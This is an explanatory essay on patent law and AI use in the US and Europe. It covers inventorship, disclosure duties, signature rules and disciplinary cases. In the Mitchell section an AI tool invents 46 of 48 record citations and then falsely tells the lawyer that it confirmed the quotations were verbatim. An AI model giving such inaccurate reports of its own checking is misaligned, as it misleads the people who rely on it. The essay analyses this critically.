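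A patent application may describe an experiment that nobody has run. Patent lawyers call this a prophetic example, and the office accepts it if the wording makes clear that the experiment has not been run. The applicant should use the present or future tense for predicted results and the past tense only for completed work. For example, "the panels resist rust for 1,000 hours" can be a legitimate prediction if the surrounding text presents it as one, but "the panels resisted rust" describes a completed test.

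The agent can find the error by comparing each number in the draft with the chemist's notebook, and the duty of reasonable inquiry seems to require at least that. She can then delete the result, rewrite it as a prediction that the chemist considers sound, or wait for a longer test. She should do so before filing, because an applicant may not add new matter to an application afterwards. If the US application corrects a mistake in an earlier foreign application, the applicant may also lose the benefit of the earlier filing date.

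If neither the agent nor the chemist notices the false result, they have probably failed to make a reasonable inquiry. They did not mean to deceive the office, so inequitable conduct is unlikely. A court could still invalidate a claim to 1,000 hours of protection if the application does not teach others how to achieve it.

The agent's position is much worse if she learns the truth after filing and keeps quiet. Suppose the examiner rejects the claims as obvious, and she replies that 1,000 hours without rust was a surprising result. If that reply persuades the examiner, the patent is granted because of the false number. A court would also have good grounds to infer intent to deceive, since she relied on a result she knew was false.

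### A claim that no human conceived

The AI tool also drafts claim 7, which adds a layer of graphene between the two coatings. The chemist never thought of using graphene.

Under the April 2024 guidance, a human inventor must have made a significant contribution to every claim, and anyone with a duty to disclose who knows that a claim lacks such a contribution must tell the office. The office took this test from its February 2024 inventorship guidance. There it applied the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors, to one person working with AI.

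The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach entirely. The *Pannu* factors now apply only when several people may be joint inventors. For a person working with AI, the test is conception, which courts define as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in the inventor's mind. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), the office now compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, and examiners will not question inventorship unless the application names an AI system as an inventor.

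The revision changes the test for claim 7 but probably not the result. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a natural person can be an inventor. If no person conceived the graphene layer, the claim has no lawful inventor, and that fact is still material under 37 CFR 1.56. Practitioners also may not pursue claims they know are unpatentable, so the agent should remove the claim rather than file it and disclose the problem.

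The answer is less clear if the chemist reads claim 7, immediately sees why graphene would help and wants to keep the claim. She can argue that scientists often understand an invention only after an instrument gives them an unexpected reading, and the office now groups AI with instruments. The argument against her is that an instrument measures what a scientist chose to test, but here the tool proposed the new layer, and a person does not become the inventor of a colleague's complete idea by understanding it.

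The Federal Circuit has not settled the question, and the office's view does not bind courts. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions and differ mainly in emphasis, with the newer one favouring applicants. If they are right, the office could grant claim 7 without asking about it, and a court could later invalidate it for reasons close to those in the 2024 guidance. The chemist would be safer if she developed the idea further, for example by finding the thickness at which graphene stops the coating from cracking, then claimed what she had worked out and kept dated notes of the work.

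Even if the inventors are named correctly, claim 7 could fail if the application does not show that they possessed what they claim. AI-generated material in the claims raises doubts about this, according to an article on Mondaq. A sentence about graphene that the tool added to the description is poor evidence that the chemist had the idea.

### An AI search that returns 200 references

The agent also runs an AI search that returns 200 earlier publications. Applicants report such publications on a form called an information disclosure statement. An AI tool could list all 200 on the form in minutes.

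Signing the form properly would take much longer, because the USPTO regards the signature as certifying that the person has reviewed both the form and each publication it lists. At 15 minutes each, 200 publications would take 50 hours. The agent should also leave out items that are clearly irrelevant or merely repeat others. The office warns that a bulk list may count as a paper filed for an improper purpose, because it wastes the examiner's time.

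Applicants have also had to pay for long lists since January 2025. According to Akopyan, the fee is $200 for more than 50 items, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200, less anything the applicant has already paid. The agent's list would cost $500, and adding one more item later would cost another $300. These fees are small compared with the cost of 50 hours of an agent's time, so they probably do little to discourage an agent who plans to skip the reading.

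A long list of references may also cause trouble after the patent issues. In *Ecto World v. RAI Strategic Holdings*, an applicant had submitted more than 1,000 references, and the record showed no reply when the examiner asked which ones deserved attention. The office told its patent board to consider this under a provision that lets the board turn away challenges based on material the office has already seen. A patent owner who buried an important article in a huge list may therefore find it harder to argue that the examiner considered it.

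If the agent reads all 200 publications and lists the 15 that matter, she does not have to list the other 185, which she reasonably found irrelevant. If she stops after 40, her obligation is less clear. She has no duty to search, and she doesn't know what the remaining publications contain. But if the tool's summary of one of them describes a two-layer coating for steel, she has a strong reason to open it. If she refuses, a court might compare that to the conscious avoidance that Judge Castel found in *Mata*. She should also confirm that every item exists.

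The office also runs AI searches. Since October 2025, applicants have been able to request an automated list of up to ten relevant documents before examination begins, and they need not respond to the list. According to IPWatchdog, the office had received only 169 requests by mid-April 2026 for a programme with 3,200 places. One attorney complained that seven of the ten documents on a list "missed the mark by miles". This is only one complaint, but it suggests that applicants should not rely on the office's search to make up for a poor search of their own.

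### When must applicants disclose AI output?

Practitioners disagree about whether a chat with an AI tool can itself be material information. Akopyan argues that the duty to disclose depends on what the person learned, whether or not it came from AI. She distinguishes an AI tool that finds a real publication from one that fabricates a reference, reveals a material fact or suggests a new theory about patentability, and believes only some of these call for disclosure.

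In the chemist's case, if the tool finds a real article on two-layer coatings, the agent should give the office the article, since the chat adds nothing to it. An article the tool made up is not evidence of anything. If the tool finds in the chemist's sales records that she sold coated steel three years ago, the agent must disclose the sale. If the tool suggests that two known coatings make the invention obvious, the examiner mainly needs the documents describing those coatings, because an examiner can judge obviousness without the tool's output.

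Other lawyers expect litigants to take a broader view. The law firm Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* tells patent litigators to prepare for accusations that an owner withheld AI-generated analyses or publications that an AI tool had found. National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* warns that deliberately withholding material information can make a patent invalid and unenforceable. The USPTO's April 2024 guidance gives the broader view some support. It says that prompts and outputs could be material if there is a question about whether a person contributed enough to a claim, and that applicants should leave close questions of relevance to the examiner.

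Akopyan's approach fits the text of the rule better, but sometimes the AI output is the only evidence. A chat log may be the only record of who first suggested the graphene layer. Or the chemist's AI simulation may predict that her coating will crack below freezing, which contradicts her agent's argument to the examiner that it works at any temperature, and there is no separate document to disclose. If the chemist has tested the simulation against real panels and trusts it, the agent should disclose the result or, better, stop making the argument. A chatbot's unsupported guess about freezing temperatures is much weaker evidence, though it might be a good reason to run a test.

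Disclosing every chat to be safe would give examiners more to read and put the chats in a file that the public can usually see once the application is published. Competitors could search them for doubts about the invention or for ideas the chemist had not yet claimed.

### AI systems cannot sign or hold accounts

The office allows people to use AI for mechanical filing tasks, such as completing forms and uploading documents. But an AI system can't sign a paper or apply a lawyer's signature. It also can't hold a USPTO.gov account, which people need for most filings after the initial application. Practitioners can sponsor accounts for support staff, but not for AI tools.

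Under the guidance, an AI agent could prepare a reply, fill in the forms and have everything ready for upload, and the lawyer would then read it and type her signature. It is less clear how much an agent may do while she is logged in. The USPTO does not regard an AI system as a user of its filing systems, but it plainly expects people to file with the help of software. It holds the person responsible if the software opens or submits papers in an application she has no authority to handle. She could lose her account and, in serious cases, face civil or criminal liability.

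AI agents that collect information can also cause trouble, because the office cuts off, without notice, anyone whose software makes unusually many requests to its databases. It directs people who want large amounts of data to its bulk downloads.

The signature rule makes an identifiable person responsible for each filing, but it does little to ensure that this person has read the filing, because typing a name takes a few seconds however long the document is.

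### Confidential inventions and export controls

The patent office's confidentiality rule, 37 CFR 11.106, closely follows Model Rule 1.6 and raises the same concerns about stored prompts and training data. The USPTO tells practitioners to understand a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and security before using it. Patent practitioners must also consider export law, which controls exports of some technical information as well as goods.

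An agent who types a description of a controlled technology into an AI tool with servers abroad may be exporting it. Keeping the servers in the United States does not remove the risk, because giving a foreign person access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the country. That person could be a vendor's engineer who can read stored prompts.

Applicants often have a foreign filing licence, the office's permission to seek a patent abroad. The licence covers sending technical information abroad for that purpose, but not for preparing a US application. An agent who uses an overseas AI service to draft a US application therefore cannot rely on the licence and may need clearance from the Department of Commerce.

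A client's informed consent solves many confidentiality problems, but a client cannot waive federal export rules. Most inventions are probably not sensitive enough to need special permission, but a coating designed for submarines might be.

### Applications ended over false signatures

The office's harshest penalties so far have been for hiding who was responsible for a filing. In October 2024 it ended proceedings in about 3,100 patent applications that carried the false signature of Jie Yang, a registered patent agent. Crouch (2025) explains in *Diamond Art Club Challenges USPTO’s Mass Termination of Chinese-Origin Applications* that most of the applications came from China through Wayne & King, a firm run by Yu "Mark" Wang, who was not a registered practitioner.

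The scheme ran from 2020 to 2022 and did not depend on AI. The office noticed that filings in Yang's name claimed the discount for very small applicants more often than its rules allow, and asked her about them in October 2022. She answered that she had not signed, prepared or reviewed those papers. Wang's firm had filed an estimated 4,000 documents that someone else had signed for her. Yang received a public reprimand and 12 months' probation, according to IPWatchdog's *New USPTO Group to Crack Down on Threats to U.S. Patent System* (2025).

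The office found that the false signatures breached both 37 CFR 1.56 and 37 CFR 11.18. Because the signatures hid who owed it the duties of candor and inquiry, the office could no longer rely on anything in the files, including the inventors' names and the replies to examiners.

The penalty fell mainly on the applicants. Crouch (2024), in *USPTO Terminates Thousands of Chinese-Origin Patent Applications Due to Forged Attorney/Agent Signatures*, thought it potentially excessive because almost all of them were Chinese companies that had unknowingly taken part in the fraud. One American applicant, the art kit company Diamond Art Club, sued in February 2025. According to Harness IP's *Does the Patent Office Care About Inventors?*, the office apparently accepted that the company had not known about the false signatures, though it had barred the company from reviving the application or using its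 filing date for a later one. Losing the date can make a patent unobtainable, because anything published in the meantime, including the company's own products, may count against a new application. A federal judge in Virginia rejected the challenge in March 2026, according to Lidgett (2026), in *Judge Backs USPTO's Ax Of Art Project Patent App*.

The office argues that applicants choose their representatives and are bound by what those representatives do. It also couldn't easily repair the files, since a reply to an examiner without a valid signature legally doesn't count as a reply. These are good reasons to end an application, but weaker reasons to deny an innocent company its filing date, especially when the company had no easy way to discover that its firm was signing with someone else's name.

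The USPTO has continued to end patent applications on these grounds. Its 2026 bulletin, *Mitigating fraud and misrepresentations in patent proceedings*, reports more than 3,800 terminations since October 2024, including over 400 in April 2026 because unauthorised people had represented the applicants. In August 2025 the office also ended more than 52,000 trademark applications and registrations connected to a single foreign filing firm, which had faked lawyers' signatures and submitted fake specimens, the evidence that a business is using a mark. Generative AI makes fake specimens easier to produce, and the April 2024 guidance specifically warns against AI-generated specimens.

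The discount claims exposed Wang's scheme because the office could count them. Counting would not reveal an invented test result in an application that a real agent has signed.

### Foreign applicants must use a registered practitioner

Since July 20, 2026, patent applicants and owners based outside the United States have needed a registered US practitioner. Companies applying for patents already needed one, so the change mainly affects individual inventors abroad. The USPTO's *Required Use by Foreign Applicants and Patent Owners of a Patent Practitioner* (2026) explains that most other countries have a similar requirement and that applications from unrepresented inventors take more of the office's time.

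The office also wanted someone it could discipline. An inventor who makes a false statement can abandon the application, which effectively ends the office's ability to ask questions. A practitioner has to cooperate with its investigations even after the client abandons the application, and can lose the right to practise. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it means a professional must now take responsibility for a reply that an inventor in Germany, for example, drafted with a chatbot.

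Karmis (2026), in *Requirement for Foreign Applicants to use Patent Practitioner*, told the office's staff how to apply this requirement. If one of several joint applicants lives abroad, a practitioner must sign the papers for all of them. Staff will not enter a reply without that signature, and examiners must confirm that a practitioner is present before holding an interview. The rule covers papers filed on or after July 20, even in older applications. An inventor abroad can still file the initial application without a practitioner to secure a filing date.

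The office received nine relevant comments on its proposal, most of them supportive. One commenter called the rule discriminatory and predicted that it would discourage foreign inventors from applying. The rule would burden individual foreign inventors, who may have turned to AI because a patent agent was too expensive. An inventor in Ohio in the same position may still file with a chatbot's help and no agent, although her errors would be just as hard for an examiner to find.

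The rule will improve checking only if practitioners read what they sign. Foreign applicants who want the cheapest service now have a reason to look for someone who will sign without reading, and the main deterrent is the risk to that person's registration. In December 2024 the office permanently excluded an attorney named Yu from practice before it for misrepresentations, in a separate case from the one involving Wang's firm.

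## In re Mitchell and the use of one AI to check another

The patent office has publicly reprimanded at least two lawyers for citing material that did not exist. In March 2025 it reprimanded Anthony Matos, who had not read the cases he cited to its trademark board. In August 2026 it reprimanded Brian Mitchell, who had asked an AI tool to confirm its own quotations from patent records and then had a different AI tool review the results. Mitchell's case raises the question of whether a lawyer can make a reasonable inquiry by having software check the work.

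### Cases found through blog posts

Tiarra and Michael Hamlett asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the USPTO that hears disputes over trademark registrations, to cancel the registration of BRONX NATIVE for clothing. Matos, who had never handled a trademark matter, represented the owners. He filed his brief in September 2023, three months after Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*.

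The Hamletts' reply identified three bad citations. The board confirmed those errors and found four more, which the USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos* lists. Three of the seven cases did not exist. The other four were real, but none discussed the point Matos cited it for, and the brief attributed an invented quotation to one of them. At the oral hearing, about ten weeks after the reply, the board asked Matos whether he had read the decisions. He said he had not, because he had no access to the publications that print them. He later told the office that he had requested the hearing to address the citations and had not known he could file anything after the Hamletts' reply.

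In *Hamlett v. Bronx Native* (2024), the board ranked Matos's errors by seriousness. Citing a decision for a point it does not discuss was bad, inventing a quotation was worse, and citing a decision that does not exist was worst. The board disregarded the brief, but Matos's clients, who owned the registration, still won. The TTABlog's *Despite Respondent's Bogus Legal Citations, TTAB Denies BRONX NATIVE Cancellation Petition* (2024) explains that the Hamletts had signed an agreement in 2018 not to challenge the registration. The Hamletts argued that the owners' lawyer had misled them into signing, but the board had no authority to decide that claim.

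### Did Matos use AI?

The record does not show that AI wrote the brief. Matos told the office that he answered the Hamletts' arguments one by one and found the cases through internet searches that led him to blog posts and articles. He admitted using a generative AI tool to learn how the board's proceedings work, but denied using one to draft the brief. The order reports this as his account, not as a finding of fact.

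The TTABlog raised the possibility that AI had played a part. *The Citation Snafu*, a commentary on a legal ethics site, suggested that Matos might eventually have admitted this, because the office ordered him to take two hours of training on generative AI. The order contradicts that suggestion. The office may have required the training because it doubted his denial, or only because it thought a lawyer who was learning procedure from a chatbot needed instruction.

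The invented cases look like a language model's work. One of them, *CEP Holdings v. Bieber*, came with quotations and a page reference that falls inside a real, unrelated decision. But even if a chatbot invented the cases, Matos may have been telling the truth. People were already publishing AI-written articles online in 2023, and he could have copied the citations from one of them.

The office did not need to settle this, because its public notice bases the discipline on his failure to read the cases. That failure would have been the same breach if a person had made them up.

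Matos admitted breaking five of the office's conduct rules, including those on competence, diligence and unwarranted legal arguments. The board had mentioned the candor rule, but the settlement left it out, perhaps because that rule covers only knowing violations. The settlement included the rule against conduct involving misrepresentation because he had presented nonexistent cases. The office noted that he had cooperated fully and shown real remorse.

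Matos did not report the reprimand to New York's disciplinary authorities, as the state's rules required. When they found out, he argued that he had not meant to deceive anyone and so had committed no comparable violation of New York's rules. In *Matter of Matos* (2025), the Appellate Division, First Department rejected this argument, found that he had broken New York's equivalent rules, including the one on misrepresentation, and publicly censured him. A lawyer can therefore be found to have broken the misrepresentation rule by citing unread cases, even without a finding of intent to deceive.

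### Magpul v. Mission First Tactical

Magpul, which makes firearms accessories, sued a competitor, Mission First Tactical, in federal court in Pennsylvania for infringing its patents on ammunition magazines. In a patent infringement case, the judge must decide what the disputed words in the patent claims mean, a step called claim construction. Judges rely mainly on the intrinsic record, which is the patent itself and its prosecution history (the file of correspondence between the applicant and the patent office). Each side proposes definitions and cites passages in the record to support them.

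Mitchell had spent a decade at Cooley, a large law firm, before starting his own in 2010. He submitted a chart for Magpul that defined ten terms from two patents. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that only two of the chart's 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and that all 26 of its citations to their prosecution histories were false.

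Mitchell told Judge Karen Marston at a hearing on April 28, 2025 that he had uploaded the intrinsic record to an AI tool and asked it for supporting citations. He then asked it to confirm that the quotations were verbatim, which it did, and to double-check its work, and it responded that it had. He said he then gave the results to a different AI, which missed the errors and "compounded the problem". He described both tools as "top of the line".

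Mitchell lost his leading role in the case, and Magpul hired one law firm for the hearing and another to take over the patent work. Mission First's lawyer, Jason Jackson, put the cost of dealing with the errors at around $10,000. Marston encouraged Mission First to ask for sanctions under Rule 11 and indicated that any penalty would fall on Mitchell, not Magpul, as Mitchell had already said it should.

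Her suggestion also avoided the question of bad faith, which Castel had to settle in *Mata* because he had raised sanctions himself. Mitchell could have answered a charge of bad faith by saying he had tried to check, however badly. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the judge only has to decide whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, so sincere trust in a second AI is no defence.

### The patent office's order

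The USPTO posted its final order in *In re Mitchell* on August 27, 2026. The office publicly reprimanded Mitchell for submitting a chart in which generative AI had invented citations to the intrinsic record. Nikolaidis describes the order as the office's first discipline based on AI. That fits the Matos order, which the office based on cases having gone unread, not on how anyone had produced them. Kline (2026) adds that Mitchell had used one tool to draft the proposed definitions and a second to review them.

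Mitchell filed his chart with a court, so he certified it under Rule 11, and the patent office's own rule on signed papers, 37 CFR 11.18, did not apply. The office disciplined him anyway. A false citation in court can therefore affect a patent litigator's right to represent applicants before the office. The Matos case shows that a state court may then add its own discipline.

A reprimand is one of the lighter penalties. A USPTO presentation on discipline lists exclusion from practice, which lasts at least five years, then suspension, then reprimand or censure. The office can also impose probation or close an investigation with a private warning, which does not count as discipline.

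The office thus gave the same kind of penalty to a newcomer who had checked nothing and to an experienced patent lawyer who had asked for several AI checks. Mitchell received public discipline despite those checks, but this doesn't prove that the office gave them no weight, because the two cases differ in other ways.

### Why the AI checks were not a reasonable inquiry

Someone defending Mitchell could say that he checked the chart three times, which is more checking than Matos or LoDuca did. The three main objections to counting those checks are that AI tools are unreliable checkers, that two tools can miss the same errors, and that the duty to check belongs to the person who signs.

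When a lawyer asks a language model whether a quotation is verbatim, the model generates its reply the same way it generated the quotation. Unless the product also searches the source document, the reply is not evidence that the quotation was compared with the source. Steven Schwartz got the same kind of false reassurance from ChatGPT in *Mata*. The USPTO warned in 2024 that simply assuming an AI tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry.

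Mitchell trusted the tools because they were expensive or well regarded, but he needed to know how accurately they copied text from patent files. Because 46 of the 48 citations were false, checking one random citation against the record would have had about a 96% chance of exposing a problem. Under the cost-benefit test of *Hays v. Sony*, a lawyer who skips such an easy and informative check has little defence.

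This objection will weaken over time. Mitchell was working in early 2025, and current tools that search uploaded documents and link each quotation to its page would probably have caught most of his errors.

The second AI might still have helped if its mistakes had been unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a drafting tool gets one citation in ten wrong and a reviewing tool misses one error in ten. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any kind of error, one citation in a hundred is still wrong after the review. But if the reviewer misses six in ten of the errors that the drafter tends to make, six citations in a hundred are still wrong.

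Mitchell's numbers suggest a strong link of this kind. If all 46 false citations were already in the chart when the second tool reviewed it, and the tool had an independent 90% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing them all would have been less than 1%. A common cause is much more likely than 46 separate lapses. The second tool may never have had the patents. Mitchell told the court that he submitted "the results" to it, and if it received only the chart, it had nothing to compare the quotations with. It could only have judged whether they sounded like patent language, which the first tool was good at producing.

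Using models from two different companies does not solve that problem. The second check has to go back to the original documents. The January 2026 slides *Introduction to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB)*, by Hieber, Johnson and McCormack, tell people who appear before the board to verify AI-generated content against primary sources and to read the cases they cite.

The last objection is that the signer must personally check the filing. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court read an earlier version of Rule 11 to mean that by signing a paper, lawyers represent that they have applied their own judgment to it. Judge Robinson relied on this idea in *Lexos* when she held that a signer cannot delegate the inquiry to a colleague. Some lawyers now take this literally. Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine* describes a memo in which Boyle, who led a US Attorney's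 Office, told his staff to verify every quotation "with your eyes" in an actual source.

Still, lawyers often get help with checking. A paralegal may compare every quotation in a brief with its source while the lawyer reads the argument. The lawyer remains responsible if the paralegal makes a mistake, but few people would call the arrangement improper. The personal duty makes more sense as a requirement that lawyers judge for themselves whether the filing is sound, including whether the checking was good enough. Mitchell did not describe looking at the record himself at any step.

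### A checker that never misses a quotation

If Mitchell had used a program that compared each quotation with its source and never made a mistake, it would have flagged the false citations in seconds, and he could have replaced or dropped them. Such a program would not need a language model, because ordinary text search is nearly that accurate when the documents are clean.

When the question is whether the quoted words exist, this removes both the unreliability and the shared blind spot. The program is assumed to be reliable, and it checks the documents themselves, so a made-up quotation would not pass just because it sounds right.

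But claim construction also depends on what the words mean in context. Suppose the parties dispute whether the "latch" in a patent claim must be metal, and the chart accurately quotes a sentence saying that the latch is "preferably steel". The program approves the quotation, although "preferably" suggests that other materials would do. The applicant may also have told the examiner, elsewhere in the file, that plastic latches were not part of the invention. The program would not find that statement, because it checks only what the chart contains. In *Lexos*, a real decision cited for the opposite of its holding would have passed the same test.

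So a perfect quotation checker can do part of a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers should be able to rely on one for that part, just as they rely on citators, the database services that flag overruled decisions, without reading every later case. The ABA's Opinion 512 similarly allows less checking by a lawyer who has tested a tool and found it accurate. The lawyer still has to read the quoted passages and enough of the surrounding text to know that they support the argument.

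The question is harder if the tool is also flawless at judging meaning. Only the personal duty would then prevent a lawyer from relying on the tool, and that duty begins to look like a formality. Rule 11 requires a belief formed after a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer with good evidence that a tool was always right could form a reasonable belief from its report. If the tool finds in one minute what would take the lawyer three hours, the client may fairly ask why it should pay for three hours.

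There are still good reasons to keep the requirement to read. The lawyer has to defend the paper at a hearing, where the judge may ask about the sentence after the one in the chart, and has to recognise when something learned later makes the paper false. The lawyer can also establish that a tool is flawless only by testing it, which means reading a good number of sources and comparing them with the tool's answers.

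Mitchell already had the documents, and at three minutes each he could have read the 48 passages in less than two and a half hours. The argument for letting software do more is much stronger in a review of thousands of documents, where nobody can read everything. A lawyer there can use a second AI to decide what to read first, and can sample the rest.

Lawyers had some warning of this before Mitchell filed his chart. At a 2023 event described in the Federal Register notice of the USPTO's April 2024 guidance, patent practitioners suggested that AI could make claim charting and document review easier, but acknowledged that people would need to verify the output.

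### Invented evidence and invented case law

Jackson told Judge Marston that the errors were particularly egregious because earlier AI cases had involved bad citations, whereas this one involved made-up evidence. Under the *Hamlett* board's ranking, however, Mitchell's false quotations from real patents seem to fall in the middle of three levels, less serious than citing a decision that does not exist. But the board was comparing errors about legal authorities and had no reason to consider evidence.

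Jackson's view has good support. An invented precedent often stands for a correct rule, as Butler Snow argued in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and a judge who throws it out can usually find the law elsewhere. But the patent office's record is the only source for what an applicant told it about a particular invention, so nothing else in the law will correct a false quotation that goes unnoticed. The quotation could also harm the lawyer's own client. Courts hold patent owners to statements they made to get the patent, and an invented statement that narrows the claims might be used against Magpul.

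The consequences can extend beyond the parties, because a patent binds everyone and competitors use a court's interpretation of it to decide what they may sell.

False evidence may also expose the client to more risk, because Rule 11's protection for represented clients does not cover factual claims that lack evidence. Magpul's lawyer argued that no authority supported penalising a company whose lawyer had accepted full responsibility, and Marston seemed to agree that Magpul should not pay. A client who knew about the false evidence would have a much weaker argument against a penalty.

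The lawyer whom Choe-Groves declined to sanction in *Disruptive Resources* had also used AI for claim construction and to pull statements from a deposition. He maintained that everything he cited was authentic and that his errors were more like taking a position the court later rejects. The judge did not accept that the errors were harmless, and warned him that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions. When a mistaken argument is about real testimony, though, the judge can still read the testimony and disagree.

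People usually worry about invented evidence because it is hard to detect, but the invented evidence in *Magpul* was at least as easy to expose as an invented precedent. Patents and their prosecution histories are generally public, and Mission First's lawyers had every reason to read them closely. Jackson was incredulous when he saw the citations and asked colleagues to make sure he was reading them correctly.

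Errors are much harder to detect when only the filer has the source, as when a patent agent's reply to an examiner quotes an inventor's unpublished test report. A second AI without access to the report cannot catch a misquotation, so the agent has to check the quotation against the report.

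## The European Patent Office's rule that parties answer for AI-assisted text

The European Patent Office (EPO) examines patent applications for 39 countries under the European Patent Convention (EPC). Its rule on AI-assisted filings is a single sentence that holds parties responsible for AI-assisted text. The EPC has no counterpart to 37 CFR 11.18, the US rule under which a person who signs a paper certifies that a reasonable inquiry was made. A patent attorney who misquotes an inventor's test report to the EPO therefore breaks fewer explicit rules than one who does so in the United States.

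### The sentence and where it came from

The rule first appeared in the April 2025 edition of the Guidelines for Examination, the EPO's manual for its examiners, and the EPO (2025) listed it among that edition's major amendments. Under the rule, parties and their representatives are responsible for what they file and for meeting the requirements of the European Patent Convention, whether or not an AI tool helped to write the document. *EPO Guidelines 2025*, from Solve Intelligence, a company that sells AI drafting software, quotes the rule in full.

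The April 2026 edition kept the sentence and gave it its own section (General Part, section 5, "The use of artificial intelligence"). According to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, the EPO also added a paragraph on how AI can support its own work and a link to its AI policy. The edition gave filers no new duties. They need not disclose that they used AI, and the section sets no standard for checking AI-assisted text and no penalty.

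### Whom the Guidelines bind

The EPO's president adopts the Guidelines under Article 10(2) EPC, the provision cited in the *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 2 December 2025* (2026). The Guidelines tell examiners how to work, and applicants can generally expect examiners to follow them, but they are not law. In the General Part, the EPO ranks the EPC first as an authority on its practice, followed by the interpretations of the Boards of Appeal, which hear appeals against the office's decisions. Under Article 23(3) EPC, board members take no instructions from the president and must comply only with the treaty, so they can depart from the Guidelines.

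Examiners rarely depart from the Guidelines. In an October 2025 consultation, users complained that when applicants cite board decisions, examiners often reply that they have to follow the Guidelines. The EPO (2025) replied that consistent practice needs a common framework, and that it updates the Guidelines each year to reflect relevant case law.

Section 5 therefore can't create a duty that the treaty lacks. An examiner may refuse an application only if they find that it breaches the EPC, for instance because the claimed invention is obvious, and not merely because the applicant failed to check an AI draft. The sentence's main effect is that an applicant whose AI tool left out an essential step cannot ask for leniency on the grounds that software wrote the description.

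### No general duty to volunteer harmful facts

Suppose the chemist with the steel coating also applies for a European patent, and her records show that she sold coated steel three years earlier. She and her agent would have to tell the United States patent office about the sale, but not the European Patent Office.

Rule 42 EPC requires the description to indicate the background technology that the applicant knows of and that helps to explain the invention. It does not require the applicant to report everything that might defeat the application. Under Article 124, the EPO may also ask for information about the prior art (earlier publications, products and uses) that other patent offices considered when they examined the same invention. Rule 141 requires an applicant who relies on an earlier application to file the search results from the office that received it, unless the EPO already has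 them. If the applicant ignores an invitation to supply this information, the EPO treats the application as withdrawn.

These provisions cover other offices' findings but not the applicant's own knowledge. A patent office's search is unlikely to find the chemist's sales records.

The sale could still destroy her patent, but only if someone finds out about it and raises it. Solve Intelligence's *EPO Guidelines 2026* explains that, under decision G 1/23, a marketed product and all its analysable properties count as prior art, even if nobody could reproduce the product.

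If a competitor raises the sale after the patent issues, the chemist loses only the claims that the sale affects. Article 138 lists the grounds on which national courts may revoke a European patent, and dishonesty toward the EPO is not one of them. Europe has nothing like the American defence of inequitable conduct, which can make a whole patent unenforceable.

Deception can still have consequences elsewhere in European law. In 2012, in *AstraZeneca*, the European Union's highest court upheld a finding that the drug company had abused its dominant market position, partly by giving national patent offices misleading information. That remedy applies only to dominant companies. In the Unified Patent Court, which hears disputes over many European patents, representatives may not misrepresent facts if they know the truth or have good reason to know it. This rule is closer to Rule 11 than anything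 that applies at the EPO.

The narrower European duty is defensible. American applicants who fear an accusation of inequitable conduct have an incentive to list every reference they can find, and an examiner who receives 1,000 references may learn less than one who receives ten. European applicants have no such incentive. But under the European approach, facts held only by the applicant, such as a private sale or a failed experiment, may never reach the examiner.

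### Who catches an invented test result

The EPO relies on its examiners and on outside parties to find what applicants leave out or get wrong. Examiners run their own search, and Article 114 lets them investigate facts that no party has raised. Once the EPO publishes an application, anyone may submit observations on whether the invention is patentable. After grant, anyone has nine months to file an opposition, which a panel of three EPO examiners usually decides.

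Opposition is the strongest of these checks because competitors have money at stake. Suppose the chemist's AI tool made up a test result showing that coated panels survived 1,000 hours of salt spray, and nobody noticed before grant. A competitor could run the test, find that the panels rust after 400 hours and file the results. The chemist could submit new tests as evidence, but she could not add a corrected figure to the patent unless the original application contained it. She might lose any claim that depends on the 1,000-hour figure.

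Under the 2026 Guidelines, the opposition panel would weigh the evidence freely. The EPO no longer chooses between two fixed standards of proof, and the panel need only be convinced that an alleged fact occurred.

However, opponents challenge only a small share of European patents. An invented result in a patent that no competitor cares about will probably stand.

The financial penalties are also weak. Under Article 104, each side in an opposition pays its own costs unless fairness calls for a different split. An opponent who spent days looking for publications that a chatbot had made up would have a good argument for recovering the expense. During examination, there is normally no opponent to compensate, so an applicant who cites invented publications mainly risks losing the argument and the examiner's trust.

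European patent attorneys can be disciplined under professional rules that require them to work conscientiously and forbid them from knowingly making false or misleading statements. As with Model Rule 3.3, the ban on false statements does not cover an attorney who honestly failed to check, although the duty to work conscientiously might. If the chemist's attorney learned the truth and then told the examiner that 1,000 hours without rust was a surprising result, she would plainly be making a false statement. If she instead said nothing more about the test, her position would be less clear, because the EPC has no equivalent of the American duty to correct the record.

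### The epi guidelines on generative AI

The council of epi, the institute to which all European patent attorneys on the EPO's list belong, approved more detailed guidelines on generative AI in November 2024, a few months before the EPO published its sentence on AI-assisted text. Solve Intelligence and other commentators trace the EPO's wording to the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, members remain responsible for their work and may not blame AI for errors or omissions. They must understand the AI tools they use, check what the tools produce, and keep prompts and other material they send adequately confidential.

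epi members must find out what their clients want before they use generative AI on a client's matter, as Solve Intelligence's *Navigating epi AI Guidelines with Confidence* explains. This is stricter than the ABA's Opinion 512, which requires consent only for self-learning tools. The rule takes more work for an attorney with 300 small clients, who has to ask each of them, than for one with 300 applications from a single client, who could give one standing instruction. epi's Professional Conduct Committee has published an anonymised opinion on how to interpret the guidelines, *Opinion from PCC on Interpretation of the Guidelines on AI*, in *epi Information*.

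epi is more generous to attorneys on fees than the ABA, which treats general tools as overhead. According to Solve Intelligence's *EPI Guidelines*, attorneys may charge for setting up or training AI tools, for subscriptions and for checking the output, as long as the amounts fairly reflect the work.

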